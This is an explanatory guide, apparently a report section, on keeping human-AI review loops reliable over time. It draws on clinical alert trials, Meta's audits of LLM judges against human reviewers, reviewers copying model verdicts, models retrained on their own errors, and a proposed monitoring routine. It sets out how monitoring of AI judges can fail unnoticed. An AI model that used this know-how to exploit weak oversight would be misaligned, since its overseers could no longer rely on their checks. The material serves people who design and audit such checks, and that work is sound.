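Many officers disregarded the tool's advice. Physicians examined 1,000 red alerts in the second trial and considered the advice safe and appropriate, or mostly so, in 92% of them. The officers followed it fully in only 19.5% and not at all in 23.2%. The physicians judged 71.6% of the officers' decisions on whether to follow the advice unjustified. Similarly, in the first month of Penda's first study, officers with the tool left serious alerts unresolved almost as often as officers who never saw them. Penda then coached them individually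 and showed them how they compared with their colleagues, after which they resolved more of the alerts and the tool's effect grew. The second trial added no such incentives, so it tested the tool as officers would ordinarily use it.

The first study may also have affected the second. During the first study, the share of visits that initially triggered a red alert fell from 45% to 35% among officers with the tool. They had apparently learned to avoid the problems it flagged, or at least to write notes that didn't trigger it. That study ended on 18 April 2025, and the second trial began enrolling patients four days later in the same network. Some officers in the second trial's control group had probably used the tool for the previous 11 weeks. If they kept what they had learned from it, the difference between the two groups would have understated the tool's effect.

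## Keeping the loop reliable over months of use

A trial measures a correction loop's error rates over one period, but these gradually go out of date as developers update the model, reviewers pick up new habits and customers ask about different things. Researchers have seldom followed a loop for long enough to see this happen. Of the 50 works that Moghaddam and Alipour reviewed, only 11 observed people and AI for more than one episode. Meta has published one of the few longer records.

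### Meta's audits of its judges and reviewers

Luo and Gao describe automated judges that decide, among other things, whether a customer-service agent failed through its own fault or because the merchant never supplied the necessary information. The judge and a reviewer label each sampled conversation independently. A label they agree on is final. When they disagree, a stronger reviewer sees both labels and the judge's reasoning, then decides. Top annotators audit a sample of these decisions, and a small group of experts can overrule them.

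When the judge and a reviewer disagree, either can be wrong. Suppose an agent asks a customer for her email address before her order number, and the judge marks this as a failure but the reviewer passes it. If the merchant's written procedure puts the order number first, the reviewer's label was wrong, and someone should tell the reviewer. If the procedure allows either order, the developers need to correct the judge. If the labelling guideline doesn't cover whether the order matters, someone has to revise the guideline.

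Meta adds the settled cases to a set of reference answers that it keeps renewing. It tests reviewers on this set, partly by planting cases without telling them. A second set stays fixed so that the team can compare each new version of the judge with the previous one on the same conversations.

The judges had been in use for over a year when Meta first audited them against independent labels on live traffic. Their net detection rate (sensitivity minus false-alarm rate) for the agent's own failures was −0.022, so they flagged failed and sound conversations at about the same rate. The usual scores for each component had looked acceptable, and the reviewers working alongside them had been making up for the judges' mistakes.

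| Audit | Net detection rate, agent's own failures | Net detection rate, gaps in the merchant's data |
|---|---|---|
| Judge, first audit | −0.022 | 0.299 |
| Judge, second audit | 0.22 | 0.45 |
| Judge, third audit | 0.33 | 0.518 |
| Judge, final audit | 0.550 | 0.686 |
| Human comparison, final audit | 0.611 | 0.553 |

At the final audit, the judge did better than the human comparison on gaps in the merchant's data and worse on the agent's own failures. Luo and Gao give no margins of error, so either difference could be due to chance. They also compared accuracy at deciding whether an agent had completed the customer's task. For one agent, the judge alone was right in 75.6% of cases, reviewers alone in 67.9%, and the combined procedure in 82.1%. For another, the figures were 75.0%, 75.0% and 81.7%.

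A separate series tracked the reviewers and the judge continuously for four and a half months on one agent in one locale. The judge's net detection rate for the agent's own failures rose by 0.55, while the reviewers' rates on four measures rose by 0.11 to 0.16. The reviewers remained ahead, but their lead on the agent's own failures shrank from 0.48 to 0.09.

The series can't show what caused these gains, because Meta revised the guidelines, released new judges, trained reviewers and changed the audit sample during those months. The judge and the reviewers also shared reference labels and guidelines, so some of the improvement may reflect them settling on the same interpretation, whether or not it was the best one. The study is observational and comes from a single company reporting on its own system.

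The improvement also stopped. Over the next ten weeks, most readings moved by no more than 0.05, and the judge lost about two-fifths of its gain on merchant data. After that, the reviewers' labels no longer differed from the audit reference on any measure. Luo and Gao treat the reviewers' accuracy from that point on as unmeasurable, rather than concluding that the reviewers had become perfect.

### Lost independence and copied labels

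Luo and Gao don't explain why the disagreements vanished. The auditors at Meta may have started to confirm the reviewers' labels by default, which would look the same as perfect reviewing. Agreement is evidence of accuracy only if the two parties reached their verdicts separately.

Suppose a model is right on 80% of yes-or-no cases and a reviewer on 85%, and their errors are independent. Both are right on 0.80 × 0.85 = 68% of cases and both are wrong on 0.20 × 0.15 = 3%, so they agree on 71%. Now suppose the reviewer copies the model's answer on a random half of the cases. They agree on all of that half and on 71% of the rest, so their overall agreement rises to 85.5%, even though the model is no better and the reviewer's accuracy has dropped to 82.5%.

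| Out of 1,000 cases | Reviewer judges independently | Reviewer copies half the time |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 680 | 740 |
| Only the reviewer right | 170 | 85 |
| Only the model right | 120 | 60 |
| Both wrong | 30 | 115 |
| Agreement | 71% | 85.5% |
| Share of agreements that are wrong | 4.2% | 13.5% |

A correction loop can fix errors only where the reviewer and the AI disagree, and copying has removed half of those disagreements. Resolving every disagreement correctly would have produced 970 right answers when the reviewer worked independently, but would now produce only 885.

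Copied labels can also make developers choose the wrong model. Suppose they build a new model that is right on 85% of cases, with errors unrelated to those of the old model or the reviewer. The new model scores 74.5% against the reviewer's independent labels, and the old one scores 71%. Both scores understate the models' accuracy, but the better model still ranks first. When half the labels are copied, the new model scores about 73% and the old one 85.5%, so the developers would keep the worse model.

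The most obvious reason reviewers copy the model is that the screen shows its verdict first. Dietz (2026), in *Human-in-the-Loop Nugget Annotation for Accountable LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, calls this the rubber-stamp effect and warns that errors compound when developers use the resulting labels to train or calibrate an automated judge. Hiding the verdict is not always enough, because reviewers may have absorbed the model's bias from earlier cases, or developers may have trained the model on the same reviewers' labels.

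Dietz proposes a different division of labour, in which people decide what a good answer must contain and a language model only checks whether each answer contains it. In her example, an expert reading answers about the avocado trade highlights a sentence on criminal groups in Mexico. The model turns the highlight into a precise question, finds the answers that address it and shows the matching passages to the expert, who can reword the question before using it. The expert chooses the criteria, but she finds them by reading existing answers, so she may overlook something that every answer left out. The tool is a prototype, and Dietz doesn't report whether it makes evaluations more accurate.

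To check for copying, a team can compare how often a reviewer agrees with the model when she judges blind and when she sees its verdict first. In the example, agreement rises from 71% to 85.5%, half the distance to 100%, as expected if she copies half the time. But agreement would also rise if the model's evidence helped her correct her own mistakes. The team can separate the two explanations by using cases the model is known to have got wrong. The reviewer gets 85% of these right when she judges for herself, but only 42.5% if she copies half the time.

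### When the model's errors become training data

In medicine, acting on a wrong prediction can change the outcome as well as the label. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* illustrates this with a patient who has severe lung failure after a stem-cell transplant. A model trained on old records gives the patient a 9% chance of survival. The hospital offers a blood-oxygenating machine only to patients with at least a 10% chance, so the patient doesn't get it and dies. When developers retrain the model on the new records, similar patients appear even less likely to survive.

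Such a model also looks better than it is. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 patients would die under normal treatment. The model flags 70 of them, along with 180 of the 900 who would survive. If doctors withhold treatment from all 250 flagged patients and they all die, there will be 280 deaths, including the 30 the model missed, and none of the 720 survivors will have been flagged. The model's sensitivity will appear to be 89% instead of 70%, and its false-alarm rate 0% instead of 20%.

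Adam, Chang and colleagues (2020), in *Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare*, simulated this process with the records of about 31,000 stays in intensive care. Whenever a model wrongly predicted a death, they changed the patient's record to show one, then updated the model on the altered records. In one test, the false-alarm rate on unaltered cases started at 20% and kept rising with further updates. A standard measure of how well the model ranked patients by risk hardly changed, so a team that monitored only the ranking would have missed the problem.

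Another test compared a model updated every year with one that nobody had updated since 1997. The updated model did much better when the records were clean but worse when they had been altered. Retraining only on the latest year's data, which can help a model adapt when hospitals change their systems, was among the worst methods because it discarded all the older, clean labels.

False alarms rose more slowly when the simulated doctors sometimes relied on their own judgement. In Adam, Chang and colleagues (2022), *Error Amplification When Updating Deployed Machine Learning Models*, one model started with a false-alarm rate of 20%, but only a random half of its false alarms entered the records as deaths. It deteriorated considerably less than a model with a 10% rate whose false alarms all entered the records, although both produced about the same number of wrong labels at first. Random corrections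 remove some of the model's most confident errors, whereas using a stricter threshold to lower the false-alarm rate removes only borderline ones.

Most of these simulations are worst cases, because real doctors don't withdraw treatment at every alert. The 2022 paper also points out that the problem can't appear in a silent trial, in which a hospital runs a model without showing doctors its predictions, because unseen predictions can't alter the records.

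A model's correct warnings can also distort the data used to retrain it. If a warning leads doctors to save a patient, the records will show dangerous symptoms followed by survival. Vaid, Sawant and colleagues (2022) simulated this in *Real-world usage diminishes validity of Artificial Intelligence tools*, using data from 130,000 patients in two hospital systems. In one simulation, they assumed that 5% of correct warnings prevented a death. After one retraining, the probability that the model ranked a patient who died as higher risk than one who survived fell from 0.82 to 0.74.

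This is a large drop for so few changed records, and it partly depends on another assumption, that 1% of the patients whom the model correctly rated as safe died because staff neglected them. Recording which warnings doctors had acted on, or leaving those patients out of the training data, only partly repaired the damage. *Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools* calls for methods that distinguish a model's effects from real changes in the patients.

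Review teams can face the same difficulty. If a team blocks every chatbot answer that the model flags, those answers never reach customers or cause complaints. A developer who then trains the next model on complaints will teach it that such answers are safe.

*Data Feedback Loops* (2022) shows that retraining a model on its own output can make it more useful while amplifying its biases. It also shows that the amplification is limited if the model's outputs resemble a random sample of the original data. For example, suppose 70 of 100 ambiguous messages are complaints. A model that always picks the more likely label will mark all 100 as complaints, and a model retrained on those labels will learn that such messages are always complaints. If the first model instead marks a random 70 as complaints, it will get more individual messages wrong but keep the share of complaints at 70%.

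A review team can limit the damage by recording with each label whether the reviewer had seen the model's verdict. It can then train on blind labels and on outcomes that the model didn't influence. If the team can no longer tell which labels were blind, it may do better to discard the suspect cases. In the 2020 simulations, leaving out every new case that the model had flagged worked almost as well as removing only the wrong labels. But this also removes most of the genuine faults from the new data, so the next model learns little about new kinds of fault.

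### What an update does to reviewers' habits

Developers still have to update models because their training data becomes stale. But Bilionis, Berrios and colleagues (2026) warn that updates to clinical models can introduce new risks. One is that reviewers have learned when to trust the old model, and those habits may not suit the new one. Bansal and colleagues (2019) showed that an update that makes an AI more accurate can make the person and the AI less accurate as a team.

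Suppose a team handles 500 delivery answers and 500 refund answers. Its reviewer has learned that the automated judge is good at deliveries and poor at refunds, so she accepts its verdicts on deliveries and decides refunds herself. Then the developers release a new judge that is better overall but is poor at deliveries and good at refunds.

| Who decides | Deliveries right | Refunds right | Total right |
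|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer alone | 400 | 400 | 800 |
| Old judge alone | 450 | 350 | 800 |
| New judge alone | 380 | 470 | 850 |
| Old judge on deliveries, reviewer on refunds | 450 | 400 | 850 |
| New judge on deliveries, reviewer on refunds | 380 | 400 | 780 |
| Reviewer on deliveries, new judge on refunds | 400 | 470 | 870 |

The update makes the judge 5 percentage points more accurate. If the reviewer keeps her old habits, the pair becomes 7 points less accurate, and the new judge would be more accurate deciding alone. Once she has learned the new judge's weakness, the pair is 2 points more accurate than before the update. If that takes her five weeks, the new judge has to stay in use for about 17 more weeks to make up for the lost accuracy, so a team that updates its judge every month would never make it up.

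Bansal and colleagues suggest measuring an update's compatibility, which is the share of the old model's right answers that the new model also gets right. On deliveries, the new judge matches at most 380 of the old judge's 450 right answers, or 84%. *Updating Clinical Risk Stratification Models Using Rank-Based Compatibility* (Ötleş, Denton and Wiens, 2023) adapts the idea to models that rank patients by risk.

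Developers can train a new model to avoid errors that the old one didn't make, but this may reduce its accuracy. In the example, it could also prevent the team from reaching 870. Telling reviewers on the first day which kinds of case have become better or worse may have fewer drawbacks, if the team has tested both versions on the same cases and has enough cases of each kind.

### A maintenance routine

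The routine below is for the team of ten reviewers described earlier, who judge about 5,000 outputs a week. They follow it in addition to their feedback schedule. Nobody has tested this combination, and the thresholds are starting points.

| Check | How often | Investigate if |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers judge a random 10% of their cases blind, and the team compares their agreement with the model on these and on other cases | Continuously, with monthly totals | The gap between the two agreement rates grows by 5 points, or disagreement almost disappears |
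| An expert judges 100 random agreements without seeing either verdict | Every month | Nine or more are wrong, if about 4% are normally wrong |
| The team recalculates reviewers' sensitivity and false-alarm rate from past cases with known answers | Every quarter | Either rate gets worse by more than 4 points |
| The old and new models answer the same fixed set of cases | Before each update | The new model is worse on any kind of case, even if its total is better |
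| The team measures the error rates of reviewers and model again | After any change to the model, guideline, product or mix of customers | The old rates no longer fit |
| The team rescores a fixed set of stored verdicts | Whenever the answer key changes | The score moves by more than the listed corrections explain |

Each stored verdict should carry the version numbers of the model, the guideline and the answer key. The team should also keep the previous model ready to restore if an update fails. Moghaddam and Alipour found that the studies they reviewed rarely specify how developers should check an update or withdraw it.

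The expert's monthly sample can also reveal copying. For the reviewer in the copying example, a threshold of nine errors in 100 agreements would give a false alarm about once in 40 months as long as she judged independently. If she started copying half the time, the team would have about a 93% chance of noticing in the first month.

If the model handles its confident cases alone and reviewers check a random 5% of them, each checked case should count 20 times when the team estimates overall accuracy. Otherwise the hard cases will dominate the estimate. *Avoiding Biased Clinical Machine Learning Model Performance Estimates* (2022) simulates both this bias and its correction by weighting, for a tool that advises doctors not to order laboratory tests whose results it can already predict.

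A routine with many alarms will often raise one by chance. With seven independent measures, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, at least one will go off in 30% of checks. Ren and Ahn (2026), in *Closed-Loop Agent Evaluation*, measured the false-alarm rate for SharpInsight, their team's Chinese-language business-analysis agent. They randomly split its 1,136 users in half 4,000 times and compared the halves on seven measures. Every alarm was false because the halves differed only by chance.

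A simple test that treated each exchange as independent raised at least one false alarm in 98% of the divisions, because a few heavy users could shift the results for a whole half. Ren and Ahn then grouped the exchanges by user and set the thresholds using half of the divisions. On the remaining divisions, false alarms fell to 4.5%, but the test now misses small problems. The agent normally fails 3.6% of the time, and the test has an 80% chance of detecting a rise of 3.2 percentage points, so failures could nearly double before the team had a good chance of noticing. Ren and Ahn have tested the method only on past data, not on a real release.

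When an alarm goes off, the team should first check what the evaluators saw. To save money, Ren and Ahn had initially shown their AI evaluators only the beginning and end of long reports, which turned out to be about 6% of the text. In a test on 20 reports, the share that passed a check for internal contradictions fell from 90% to 5% when the evaluators saw the full text instead of the excerpts, even though the agent had not changed.

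The outcome measure may also be misleading. SharpInsight's users came back within a week more often after a failed session than after a successful one (79% compared with 60%). Many of those who returned after a failure were repeating the same request, so a team that took returning as a sign of satisfaction would have wrongly concluded that users were happier with failed sessions.

If the evidence and the outcome measure are sound, the team can look for the cause in the reviewers, the guideline and the model. After an alarm, Meta investigates both the reviewers and the judge without assuming which is at fault. It tested reviewers every two weeks, which led to more than 70 reassignments. After investigations on two products, the share of failed conversations detected rose from 58% to 80% on one, and the share of gaps in merchants' data detected rose from 24% to 81% on the other. Luo and Gao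 don't claim that the investigations caused all of this improvement. Some of it would probably have happened anyway, because an unusually bad reading is often followed by a better one.
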